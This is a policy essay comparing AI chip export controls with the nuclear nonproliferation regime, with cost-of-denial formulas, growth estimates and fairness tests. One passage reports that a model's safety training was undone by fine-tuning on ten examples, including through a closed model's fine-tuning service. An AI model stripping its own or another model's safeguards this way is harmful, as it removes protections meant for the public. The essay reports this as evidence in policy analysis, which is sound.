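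Open-weight models weaken any restriction on hosted models, because their publishers cannot see who is using them or suspend an account. How much this matters depends on how far open models trail hosted ones. If an open model can already do a dangerous task well, refusing that task on a hosted service mainly inconveniences people who obey the rules. If only the hosted model can do it, the restriction still offers some protection. Providers would therefore do best to concentrate their strictest safeguards on tasks that open models can't yet do, and relax others as open models improve. Egan estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months, so providers would have to review their choice of tasks often.

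Gomes argues that restriction without a supervised alternative can make matters worse, because users move to places without oversight. He cites a 2025 survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. He also cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months, or roughly 5,000 chips if each cost $30,000. The survey covers employees who ignored office rules, so it is weak evidence of how governments behave. The smuggling case is better evidence that buyers find other suppliers when demand is strong, but it doesn't show how many buyers the controls stopped.

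He prefers to let model weights circulate and build the checks into the chips. That would require new hardware in data centres around the world, and older chips would remain in use for years. In the meantime, he expects subsidised access to monitored cloud services to keep a larger share of users where someone can detect misuse. Most hospitals and schools would probably accept the monitoring if the service were cheap, worked in their language and seemed likely to be available the following year. People determined to escape supervision would still look elsewhere, but a provider could more easily notice those who stayed.

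## What denied access costs

A country without an enrichment plant can buy reactor fuel, and a country that cannot import AI chips can often rent them or download a model. What a refusal costs therefore depends on the best alternative that remains. For one country in one year,

Cost of denial = F − S + I,

where F is the value of full access, S is the value of the best permitted substitute, and I is what the government spends on insuring itself in case the supplier withdraws that substitute. If full access would be worth $10 billion, the substitute is worth $9.5 billion and the government spends $100 million on reserves, denial costs $600 million.

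The formula counts only civilian value. Some governments want enrichment partly to keep a bomb within reach, but the formula leaves out the loss of that option because removing it is the purpose of the refusal. The insurance term can be large even when the substitute works perfectly, since it depends on how much the government trusts its supplier.

### Doing without nuclear power

Reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). That was 9 percent of the world's supply, down from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s, because other sources grew faster. *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA, which is separate from the IAEA), puts nuclear power at 16 percent of electricity in advanced economies and close to 5 percent in emerging and developing ones. So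 most countries already get most of their electricity in other ways.

Those other ways are often cheaper. The investment bank Lazard estimates what electricity from a new plant costs over the plant's life, including construction. Utility Dive reports its ranges as $175 to $255 per megawatt-hour for nuclear power, $51 to $129 for efficient gas plants, $40 to $98 for large solar farms and $37 to $99 for onshore wind. Solar and wind do not produce on demand, so a country that relies on them also has to pay for storage or backup. Lazard finds that gas offers the cheapest on-demand power where demand is high and gas is cheap, although a turbine shortage has made the wait for a new plant much longer.

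Lazard's nuclear figures reflect American construction costs, which are unusually high. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion. The World Nuclear Association's *Economics of Nuclear Power* also cites a 2020 study of several countries that put the lifetime cost of nuclear power at $42 per MWh in Russia and $102 in Slovakia, using a 7 percent discount rate. A country that could build as cheaply as Russia would lose a source of low-cost electricity if nobody sold it a reactor. At American prices, being refused a reactor might even save a country money, though its government could still want reactors to cut carbon emissions or fuel imports.

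Take-up of nuclear power and its price determine the loss, as in a hypothetical country that uses 200 TWh of electricity a year and has a $450 billion economy. If it is refused reactors that would have supplied 5 percent of its electricity, and replacement power costs $20 more per MWh, it loses $200 million a year, or 0.04 percent of output. If the reactors would have supplied 16 percent and replacement power costs $50 more per MWh, it loses $1.6 billion a year, or 0.36 percent. The larger loss would be a noticeable burden, but it assumes the country would have built a large fleet cheaply.

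### Why forgoing enrichment costs little

Few countries face that loss today, because suppliers generally sell reactors but withhold enrichment technology. In the World Nuclear Association's breakdown, a kilogram of reactor fuel cost $1,663 at September 2021 prices. Enrichment accounted for $401 of this, or 24 percent (7.3 separative work units at $55 each). The rest went on uranium, converting it to gas and making the fuel assemblies.

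Enrichment has become much more expensive since then. American reactor operators paid an average of $108.70 per unit in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). At that price, the enrichment in a kilogram of fuel costs about $794. But the kilogram produces about 360 megawatt-hours of electricity, so enrichment adds only about $2.20 to the cost of each megawatt-hour.

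| Type of nuclear electricity | Total cost per MWh | Enrichment's share at $2.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing US reactors, 2023 average | $31.76 | 7% |
| New US reactor, low estimate | $175 | 1.3% |
| New US reactor, high estimate | $255 | 0.9% |

The first row comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025), an American industry publication. It covers fuel, operation and continuing investment but leaves out the original construction cost, so enrichment looks larger there. The lower rows are a better guide for a country deciding whether to build a reactor. If the price of enrichment doubled again, the electricity would cost about 1 percent more.

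Owning the plant would save less than the $2.20, since someone would still have to build and run it. A large reactor that uses 20 tonnes of fuel a year needs about $16 million of enrichment annually at the 2025 price. (This assumes the association's figure of 7.3 units per kilogram, which is higher than in the earlier fuel example mainly because the plant leaves less uranium-235 in the tails.) A country with one or two reactors would struggle to recover the cost of an enrichment plant by avoiding a bill that small, and it would be competing with companies that each supply dozens of reactors.

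The United Arab Emirates gave up uranium enrichment in 2009 and gets roughly 40 TWh a year from its four reactors. At $2.20 per MWh, enrichment for that electricity costs about $88 million a year. The UAE's economy produces more than $500 billion a year, so even if the country could enrich uranium for nothing, it would save less than 0.02 percent of that output.

The calculation changes if a country has a very large reactor fleet, and so might run an enrichment plant at a competitive cost, or if suppliers will not reliably serve it. Iran has argued that it cannot rely on suppliers. Its foreign minister also gave "independence and dignity" as reasons for enriching, which do not depend on the price of enrichment.

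### Insuring against a fuel cut-off

Reactor operators can protect themselves by stockpiling uranium, which does not go out of date. At the end of 2025, American operators owned the equivalent of 118 million pounds of uranium oxide, nearly three times the 40.9 million pounds in the fuel they loaded that year, according to the EIA. Some of it was still at plants that convert, enrich or assemble fuel, including plants abroad, so not all of it was ready to load.

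At the 2025 average price of $58.46 a pound, the stock would be worth about $6.9 billion. If the operators could have earned 5 percent on that money elsewhere, holding the stock costs them $345 million a year. American reactors generate around 780 TWh a year, so this insurance adds about 44 cents per MWh.

Operators can also line up a second supplier. Several European Union countries run Russian-designed VVER reactors, which need fuel assemblies made to fit them. World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* reports that all of their operators had contracts with non-Russian suppliers by the end of 2025. Even so, Russian deliveries of enrichment to the EU rose from 2.45 million to 2.735 million separative work units in 2025, although S&P Global notes that Russia's share slipped to 22.6 percent. In the United States, foreign plants supplied 77 percent of the enrichment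 that operators bought in 2025, and Russia was the largest foreign source.

Countries with reactors normally depend on foreign enrichment, including the United States, which has thousands of nuclear weapons. They can tolerate this dependence because several countries sell enrichment and enriched uranium can be stored for years.

### What AI might add to output

With AI, the value of full access is a forecast rather than a market price, and economists' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

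Daron Acemoglu of MIT made one of the lowest estimates of AI's economic benefit in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI will affect about 4.6 percent of the economy's work within ten years and save an average of about 14 percent on that work. Multiplying the two gives a rise of 0.66 percent over the whole decade in total factor productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital. He expects output to rise somewhat more, by around 1 percent, because companies would also invest more.

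In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use Acemoglu's method with different evidence. The method multiplies the amount of work AI affects by the savings on that work, so the result grows quickly if either is larger. Their estimates range from roughly Acemoglu's figure to well over ten times as much. They also made an estimate by assuming that AI would raise productivity about as much as electricity and information technology did.

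*Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies*, a 2025 OECD study by Filippucci and colleagues, accounts for differences between countries in industry and AI adoption. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumes that American companies adopt AI gradually. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has published global estimates of AI's economic effects, which its January 2026 update tied to how quickly countries adopt AI and how well prepared they are.

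| Estimate | What AI raises | Addition per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US total factor productivity | About 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | US output, to 2035 | About 0.15 |
| Aghion and Bunel, by task | Productivity | 0.07 to 1.24, median 0.68 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from past technologies | Productivity | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| OECD | Labour productivity in the US and UK | 0.4 to 1.3 |
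| IMF, April 2025 | World output, 2025 to 2030 | About 0.5 |
| IMF, January 2026 | World output, medium term | 0.1 to 0.8 |

The rows measure slightly different things, so the comparison is rough. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) gives an even higher figure, suggesting that AI could add around two percentage points a year to growth in Asia and the Pacific. That figure is better read as potential than as a forecast.

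*The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an IMF working paper by Cerutti and colleagues, is the study that deals most directly with unequal access. It models a world economy in which countries differ in their exposure to AI, their preparedness for it, and their access to data and technology. In the model, AI's effect on growth was more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparedness and access narrowed the gap, but Cerutti and colleagues thought they were unlikely to close it.

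Denied access accounts for only the part of that gap that would disappear if the restriction were lifted, and none of these studies isolates that part. A country where most people farm, or where many offices lack a reliable internet connection, will gain less from AI even if it can import any chip. Among rich countries too, the OECD study projects gains up to 50 percent smaller in some G7 members than in the United States and Britain, and no chip quota explains the difference.

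### Where the compute is

AI compute is far more concentrated than electricity generation. Gomes cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that give the United States about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 percent, with all other countries sharing the remaining tenth. By these figures, Americans have about 140 times as much per person as people outside the two countries. Epoch's data cover only a fraction of the world's AI chips, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but better data would be very unlikely to reverse the overall pattern.

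In 2024, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found public cloud services offering AI chips in only 30 countries. They counted 49 cloud regions with such chips in the United States and China and 52 in the rest of the world. They called countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", countries with chips suited mainly to running models the "Compute South", and countries with neither a "Compute Desert".

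A company in a country without AI data centres can still use a model by sending requests to a data centre abroad, unless a law, the provider or a poor connection stops it. A model's answers are easier to send across borders than reactor fuel. The concentration of data centres most affects countries that want to train their own models.

A rough calculation turns a shortage of training compute into a delay, if better algorithms keep halving the compute needed every eight months, as Egan estimates. Suppose a country has a fixed amount of compute, and the leader has R times as much. The country can match the leader's present model after

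Delay = 8 months × log₂ R,

provided that it learns of the better algorithms. With an eighth of the leader's compute, the wait is three halvings, or two years. With a hundredth, it is about four and a half years. This is pessimistic for most countries, since they can use other people's models and have no need to train their own.

### The price of being late

The simplest way to price a delay is to assume that the country follows the leader's path and always stays the same distance behind. If AI adds g percent a year to output and the country is L years late, it lacks the last L years' additions, so its output is lower by about

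Loss = g × L percent.

The loss recurs every year until the country catches up. It does not grow, because both countries keep adding g percent a year. The figures below are illustrative, not a forecast for any country.

| AI's addition per year | 4 months behind | 1 year behind | 2 years behind | 5 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.17% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
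| 1.3% | 0.43% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 6.5% |

Malaysia is one of the five countries for which Holland & Knight report a new licence requirement from November 2026. Its economy is worth roughly $450 billion a year. If AI adds 0.5 percent to that annually, a four-month delay would cost Malaysia about $750 million a year, and a two-year delay would cost $4.5 billion a year, or about $130 per person. Across the lowest and highest rates in the table, the annual cost of delays of up to two years ranges from $150 million to $11.7 billion.

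These figures are for a delay across the whole country, but the American rule does not delay everyone. American companies can still install chips in Malaysia without a licence and rent them to Malaysians, who can also use models hosted abroad. The delay falls on organisations that want to own chips, such as a Malaysian cloud company or a ministry that will not let a foreign firm handle its records. If a tenth of AI's benefits depended on such organisations, and they were two years late, the loss would be 0.1 percent of output, or $450 million a year. The tenth is a guess, and the estimate leaves out what Malaysia might have earned by running data centres for customers elsewhere.

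Even this reduced figure is a larger share of the economy than the UAE's entire enrichment bill. But at the bottom of the range for AI's effect, it would be $90 million, or 0.02 percent of the economy, about the same share as the enrichment bill.

### Slow adoption and free models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to prefer the lower end of the range. They expect AI's benefits to take decades to arrive, because once a new model exists, someone has to build a product around it, and organisations then have to change their procedures, train staff and satisfy regulators. Factories likewise gained little from electric motors at first, when owners just replaced a central steam engine with them. The large gains came much later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

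Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only an estimated 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown since then. Still, a hospital that needs two years to approve software loses little if its model is four months older than the best available.

Four months is also roughly the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, by Epoch's estimate. Egan recounts that DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, with roughly the same performance. On that basis, a country denied every hosted service would fall in the first column of the table, as long as it had the chips to run the models it downloaded.

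The cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, also fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Gomes quotes. Small open models can now run on an ordinary computer. For summarising letters or answering routine questions, the best permitted substitute may already be nearly as good as full access.

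Slow adoption weakens the case for a large loss less than it appears to. It is a reason to expect a low g, perhaps for many years, but it does not shorten L. If organisations learn to use AI only by using it, a country that starts two years late will also redesign its hospitals and offices two years late. The slow-adoption argument is strongest when the country can start learning on an older or weaker model, so it relies heavily on open-weight models.

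The models also come from companies that could stop publishing them. If that happened, the country would keep the models it already had, but its four-month lag would grow by a month every month.

### Too few chips to run the model

A downloaded model does nothing without chips, and a shortage of them can cost much more than a delay.

Suppose AI has added 0.5 percent a year for ten years, so that it now accounts for 5 percent of the leader's output. A second country has an open model four months behind the leader's, but only enough chips to meet half of its demand. If the benefits are proportional to use, the second country loses half of the 5 percent, plus a little more because its model is older. It loses about 2.6 percent of output in total, some 15 times the loss from the delay alone. In practice the loss would be smaller if the armed forces did not take the chips, because the country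 would presumably use them for the most valuable work first.

Falling prices help but do not solve the problem, because people make more requests when each one costs less, and newer models often use far more computation per answer. Gomes adds that a country with cheap access through a foreign company depends on that company instead of on hardware. In this example, a country that can rent all the compute it wants loses nothing until the supplier withdraws, but it bears the risk that this will happen.

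### When a delay gets more expensive

The lag formula assumes that each year's progress is worth the same. If AI speeds up research, including research on AI, later years may be worth more. For example, if AI adds 0.5 percent to output in the first year and each year's addition is 20 percent larger than the last, a country that stays two years behind is missing 1.9 percent of output after five years and 4.7 percent after ten, compared with a steady 1 percent in the original illustration.

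The delay may also grow. Egan expects the country with the most compute to train the best systems, run more experiments and so discover better methods sooner, which would make the gap increasingly hard to close. A country that starts two years behind and moves at 80 percent of the leader's speed will be four years behind after a decade. If g is 0.5, its loss will have doubled to 2 percent.

The two effects fall on different countries. A longer delay is mainly a problem for countries trying to build leading models themselves, above all China. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that bans on shipping advanced chips are a problem for his company and that money never has been. Malaysia mostly buys AI, so it can keep pace as long as others sell or publish their models promptly. But it would still feel the first effect, since any fixed delay would do it more harm as progress accelerated.

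How likely this is depends on whether faster research speeds up growth in the wider economy, where Narayanan and Kapoor see the bottleneck. A laboratory might produce a better model every month while hospitals kept approving software at the old rate. The leading country would then gain an advantage first in fields that can adopt new models quickly, such as software and perhaps weapons research, and only later in national output.

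### Insuring against an AI cut-off

A government can estimate what protection is worth from the loss it would prevent. Suppose Malaysia sees a 2 percent chance of losing foreign AI services for a year and expects that loss to reduce its output by 2.5 percent. Both figures are invented. The expected cost is 0.05 percent of output, or $225 million a year, so Malaysia could reasonably pay up to about that much for complete protection, though a cautious government might pay more.

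The obvious protection is a national reserve of chips and open-weight models. At the earlier example's rate of 10,000 tokens a day per person, Malaysia's 35 million people would need about 2,700 chips, costing $81 million at $30,000 each. Chips age quickly. If the government replaced them every four years, they would cost about $20 million a year before electricity, buildings and staff, which is good value by the standard above.

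If people relied on AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves, they might use 100 times as many tokens. The same reserve would then need $8.1 billion of chips and cost about $2 billion a year, or 0.45 percent of Malaysia's output. Malaysia would do better to protect a few essential services and accept the risk for the rest. For comparison, American reactor operators hold nearly three years of uranium for perhaps 44 cents per MWh.

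China is attempting something much larger, a chip industry that will eventually need no foreign supplier. By Egan's account, it has put close to $100 billion into this effort through a state investment fund. Not all of that spending counts as insurance, since China would want a chip industry anyway.

Few other countries could afford this, so most would have to build their reserves with imported chips. A utility worried about Russian enrichment can buy from France, Britain or the Netherlands instead. But a Malaysian company that wants chips in case the United States cuts off its AI services has to find a supplier willing to apply for an American licence.

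## Can unequal access be justified?

At the prices given earlier, South Korea spends less than $400 million a year on enrichment for its reactors, or about 0.02 percent of its output, but its leaders have resented having to buy it. During negotiations with the United States over a new nuclear agreement in the early 2010s, they thought it deeply unfair that Japan, another close ally, could enrich and reprocess while South Korea could not. Tannenwald writes in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the country's leading newspaper called the American negotiator the "non-proliferation Taliban". So a government can object to a refusal that costs it very little. An expensive refusal might still be fair if it prevents something much worse.

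### The argument over nuclear inequality

Joseph Nye, an American political scientist who helped run President Carter's nonproliferation policy, defended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in a 1985 article called "NPT: The Logic of Inequality". In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987), he said many states accept the treaty's unequal rights for a practical reason, which is that they want their neighbours to stay without the bomb and want inspectors to check. But he thought support for the treaty would be hard to maintain if the superpowers did nothing to rely less on their own nuclear weapons.

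Nye (2005) later argued in a newspaper column that there is a strong moral case for stopping proliferation, whatever Iran or North Korea claim as sovereign states, because it increases the danger to everyone. He did not think Article VI required prompt disarmament where that would make the world less stable, but he thought the nuclear-weapon states should reduce the role of their weapons and avoid new programmes that suggest they might use them.

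The phrase "nuclear apartheid" expresses the view that unequal access is unjust. Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the country's May 1998 nuclear tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). He asked why India's nuclear weapons would be dangerous if such weapons made the five recognised powers safer. In his view, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made the inequality permanent by extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995. He also pointed out that many states without nuclear weapons were protected by an ally's, but those in Africa and southern Asia were not. India wanted either universal disarmament or equal security.

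Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, calls this the argument from consistency and finds it weak. Most societies let only licensed doctors prescribe morphine, and nobody else can reasonably complain if the rule protects the public. One country's possession of a bomb also doesn't show that another would be better off with one. Bass takes seriously the charge that the world order is racist and hypocritical, but he thinks the remedy is fairer policies from powerful countries, since nuclear weapons "do not lift people out of poverty". He holds the existing nuclear powers to the same standard and finds that most fall short.

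Christopher Ford, an American lawyer and former nonproliferation official, gives fairness less weight. He calls an unfair outcome that prevents nuclear horrors "a perfectly good solution", as quoted in *Is It's Not Fair a Childish Response to Being Denied Nuclear Weapons* (Foreign Policy In Focus). In *Haves and Have-Nots* (New Paradigms Forum), he observes that disputes over access to other technologies have not usually been so moral in tone.

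Tannenwald responds well to Ford by arguing that unfairness can itself weaken security. Governments that support the NPT and have no plans for a bomb have refused stronger inspections and stricter rules on withdrawal because they see these as one more burden on countries without nuclear weapons. She accepts that international rules can be unequal if the inequality has a principled basis. For the NPT, that basis was that the inequality would eventually end, even if the end was distant. Harald Müller, a German scholar of arms control, similarly argues that the nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm is destroying the legitimacy of a treaty that has otherwise been remarkably successful.

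These arguments suggest five tests for a rule that gives some states less access to a technology than others. The rule should make the excluded states themselves safer, and they should have agreed to it. The privileged states should accept duties in return and compensate the others for what they lose. No milder rule should be able to achieve the same result. A rule that fails one test might still be defensible, but one that fails most of them needs a very strong justification.

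### Does the rule protect the states it excludes?

For most members, the NPT passes this test for the reason Nye gave. In the 1970s West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing plants, and Argentina then felt it had to keep up. Both countries later joined the treaty, and each is safer because the other has no bomb.

Unequal access is hardest to justify in India's case. China attacked India in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later, and Singh says India sought international security guarantees and found none. Giving up the bomb would have left India facing a neighbour that the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

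With AI, the answer depends on whom a rule is meant to stop. A rule that kept terrorists from getting help with a pathogen would protect people in Beijing and Kuala Lumpur as much as people in Washington. But the chip rules are mainly meant to slow China's military progress, which gives China no added security. Malaysia might gain some if the controls helped prevent a war in Asia. But it has little reason to fear an Indonesian data centre the way Argentina feared a Brazilian bomb, so states' main reason for accepting the NPT is largely missing.

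### Did they agree to it?

The states the NPT restricts signed it, and they can withdraw. Some agreed under pressure, and others feel they did not get what they bargained for. In 1995 Arab governments accepted the treaty's indefinite extension after the parties adopted a resolution calling for all states in the Middle East to join. The parties later scheduled a regional conference for 2012, but it never took place. An Egyptian ambassador said the region had been "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". Even France, one of the five states the treaty favours, complained in a 1960s note that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" (quoted in Dombey, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*).

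The United States sets its chip rules alone. Malaysia did not sign the November 2026 rule and cannot withdraw from it. Defenders can reply that a seller doesn't need a customer's consent to refuse a sale, and that no country has a right to American chips. This reply is weaker because the rules also cover advanced chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so a buyer that the United States refuses cannot simply buy from Taiwan instead.

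Rivals are especially unlikely to consent. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues believe the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. O'Keefe suggests that the allies who control the chip supply chain could adopt procedures to check the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". This would give the Netherlands and Japan more influence but would not help countries outside the group.

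### What do the privileged states owe?

Article VI requires the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate towards disarmament. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five states are modernising their forces. Tannenwald notes that no institution monitors disarmament the way the IAEA monitors the nuclear material of non-nuclear-weapon states. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons impose the same bans on all their members, so arms control does not require unequal duties.

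The NPT therefore does poorly on performance, but other states can at least hold its five privileged members to a written promise. The chip rules contain no such promise. A Chinese buyer of H200s must screen its customers and report on them, but the United States doesn't offer to open its own data centres in return.

Disarmament has no clear equivalent in AI, since almost nobody wants the leading countries to give up AI. A more realistic duty would be for them to submit to the same safety tests as everyone else. O'Keefe's proposed domestic regulation would create such a duty, though he admits that governments may be lenient with national champions and with systems they develop for themselves.

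### Do the excluded get anything back?

Article IV was supposed to compensate states for giving up the bomb. It delivered much less than many of them expected, as the dates of the first power reactors show. But a state without nuclear weapons could still build power stations, because the treaty withholds the weapon and leaves the economic benefit available.

A limit on compute withholds both civilian benefit and military capability. Bass could tell countries without the bomb that they weren't missing a way out of poverty, but nobody can say that as confidently about AI. Compute controls therefore require more compensation than the NPT did, yet the American rules include no promises to the countries they restrict. Those countries can reduce their loss by buying hosted access at the market price or downloading a free model, but ordinary trade is not compensation. Benefit-sharing proposals would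 compensate them better if governments adopted them.

### Would a milder rule work?

The NPT itself is fairly mild, banning weapons but letting states keep the rest of the nuclear industry under inspection. Suppliers' later efforts to stop the spread of enrichment go further. Tannenwald writes that to many states they look like the haves "pulling up the drawbridge behind them". Suppliers can answer that inspectors at an enrichment plant might not give enough warning of a move toward weapons. Whether the stricter policy is justified depends on how much warning is enough.

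Several proposals are milder than limiting a country's chips. O'Keefe's proposed agreement would cover only models with seriously dangerous capabilities. Horowitz and Kahn would rely mostly on bodies like those that regulate medicines and aviation. They point out that more physics PhDs also make it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, yet "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons".

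None of these would restrain the Chinese army, which can run its own model without safeguards. If the aim is to slow a rival's armed forces, it is hard to think of a milder measure that would work as well as a chip limit. The limit is much harder to defend when it falls on a Malaysian cloud company whose customers someone could check.

How long a limit lasts also matters. The NPT's critics object above all to its seemingly permanent inequality. Horowitz and Kahn think export controls can give a country time before competitors catch up, and that the real policy question is how to use that time. A government could therefore make a limit milder by setting an end date or stating the conditions for lifting it.

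### The strongest case for restriction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI could give attackers an advantage in some fields that defenders cannot quickly overcome. A pathogen can spread before anyone makes a vaccine, and power and water companies often run old software that is hard to update. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends that governments track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards on the models themselves.

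Hatz summarises the two other parts of their strategy. One is to strengthen American competitiveness, and the other is a form of deterrence in which rival powers could each sabotage the other's AI infrastructure if it tried to achieve dominance. That would give China some protection against an American monopoly, but none to countries unable to carry out such an attack.

The evidence about biological risk has become more worrying. In 2024 O'Keefe cited tests by the research organisation RAND in which language models gave would-be attackers advice that was inaccurate, inconsistent or easy to find online. In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that leading models were better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. O'Keefe expected inexperienced attackers to need this kind of practical help most, although they would still have to grow the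 virus themselves. The institute also found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024, and models have improved since.

Gomes opposes broad restrictions, but he cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training by retraining it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. He adds that the AI Security Institute found existing protections against such tampering insufficient. This supports caution about publishing the weights of a dangerous model. But Qi and colleagues also succeeded with a closed model, through the developer's own fine-tuning service, so keeping weights secret does not by itself prevent this.

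The best argument for acting early is that governments can correct an unnecessary restriction more easily than one that comes too late. A government can lift an unnecessary licence requirement after a few years, and the country it restricted can recover at least part of what it lost, but nobody can recall published weights or a released pathogen.

### Resilience and the concentration of power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks, whichever model the attacker used. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. An email filter or a bank has much more information and can stop the fraud later. Software companies can also use AI to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them.

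Critics of restriction also think it creates dangers. If everyone depends on a few approved models, a single flaw can affect everyone, and the companies and governments that control those models gain much power. As training becomes cheaper, officials would have to monitor ever smaller developers to keep the restriction working.

Hendrycks and his co-authors have a strong reply on biology, because people can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took about 11 months to reach the public. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders can intervene elsewhere. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and cities can test sewage for new diseases. These measures would also help against natural epidemics. But they would take years to put in place everywhere, so they are an incomplete answer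 to a model that becomes dangerous next year.

Export limits add to the concentration of power over AI, although supporters of restriction can argue that this power is already concentrated because so few companies have the chips, and that publishing models won't change this. The limits also let one government decide how much of an important resource other countries may own, and those countries have reason to worry about this even if they trust its current leaders.

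Several governments have objected to unequal access. When the United States announced country quotas on AI chip exports in January 2025, they applied to 17 of the European Union's 27 members. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. That July, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

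China's objection is partly self-interested, since China restricts exports of its own critical minerals. The European objection is harder to dismiss, because France and Poland belong to the same single market and military alliance, yet only Poland had a quota. To treat like cases fairly, the United States would at least have to explain the difference.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District but writes as a researcher, raises the practical objection that restriction can push users beyond anyone's oversight. The reply is that illegal routes are slower and more expensive, and some people will give up. Still, American officials need Malaysia's customs service to catch smuggled chips. If Malaysians think the rules are unjust, they may put less effort into enforcing them, much as NPT members have refused stronger inspections.

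### Comparing harm averted with the cost of denial

A restriction is proportionate if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than what it costs. For one year,

Net benefit = p × s × H − C,

where p is the probability that AI leads to a particular disaster that year, s is the share of that probability which the restriction removes, H is the harm the disaster would do, and C is the cost of denial, calculated as in the previous section.

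Suppose AI adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic that would cost $10 trillion, somewhat less than the International Monetary Fund's early estimate of the output lost to Covid-19. The expected harm from AI would then be $50 billion a year.

A broad rule might limit who may own chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which together produce roughly $5 trillion a year. If it costs them 0.1 percent of output, as in the earlier Malaysian example, C is $5 billion. A narrow rule might instead make AI providers withhold detailed help with dangerous pathogens from everyone except vetted laboratories. If 100,000 researchers worldwide each lose work worth $5,000 a year through wrongful refusals and paperwork, C is $500 million. All these figures are assumptions.

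| Rule | Share of risk removed | Harm averted per year | Cost per year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, works well | 30% | $15 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Broad, works moderately | 10% | $5 billion | $5 billion | 0 |
| Broad, works poorly | 2% | $1 billion | $5 billion | −$4 billion |
| Narrow, open models lag behind | 5% | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
| Narrow, open models can do the same | 0.5% | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion | −$0.25 billion |

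With p fixed, the result depends on s, the share of the risk that the rule removes. For the broad rule, s is probably low, because a terrorist group that wants help with a pathogen needs only a capable model and perhaps a handful of chips, which it could rent. A limit on owning thousands of chips in Malaysia would barely affect such a group.

Nobody knows p either, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of catastrophic AI risk are too unreliable to guide policy. But we can calculate how large p must be for a rule to be worth its cost. The threshold is 0.5 percent a year for the moderately effective broad rule and, as long as open models lag behind, 0.1 percent for the narrow rule. Someone who thinks p lies between these figures should support the narrow rule and oppose the broad one. Someone who has no idea can still compare the two rules, because p and H are the same for both.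 In this example, the moderately effective broad rule removes 2 percent of the risk per billion dollars of cost, and the narrow rule removes 10 percent.

A very large H can make nearly any restriction on any technology look proportionate. If the disaster would cost $1,000 trillion, the moderately effective broad rule would be worthwhile even if p were only one in 20,000 a year. Because this reasoning could justify so much, there is good reason to also ask whether a milder restriction would work.

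The value of the broad rule also depends on what other protections are already in place. Suppose governments adopt the narrow rule first, which leaves $47.5 billion of expected harm, and then use better vaccines and ventilation to halve the damage an epidemic would do. Adding the moderately effective broad rule would then prevent only about $2.4 billion of harm a year and still cost $5 billion. Such measures therefore weaken the case for broad restriction, even if they can't replace restriction entirely.

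The total also doesn't show who pays. When the broad rule works well, the whole world shares the $15 billion of harm averted, while five countries bear the $5 billion cost. The countries that gain could compensate those five in full and still benefit. If they are unwilling to, the five have reason to doubt that the rule is worth as much as its supporters claim.

### Chip limits against a rival state

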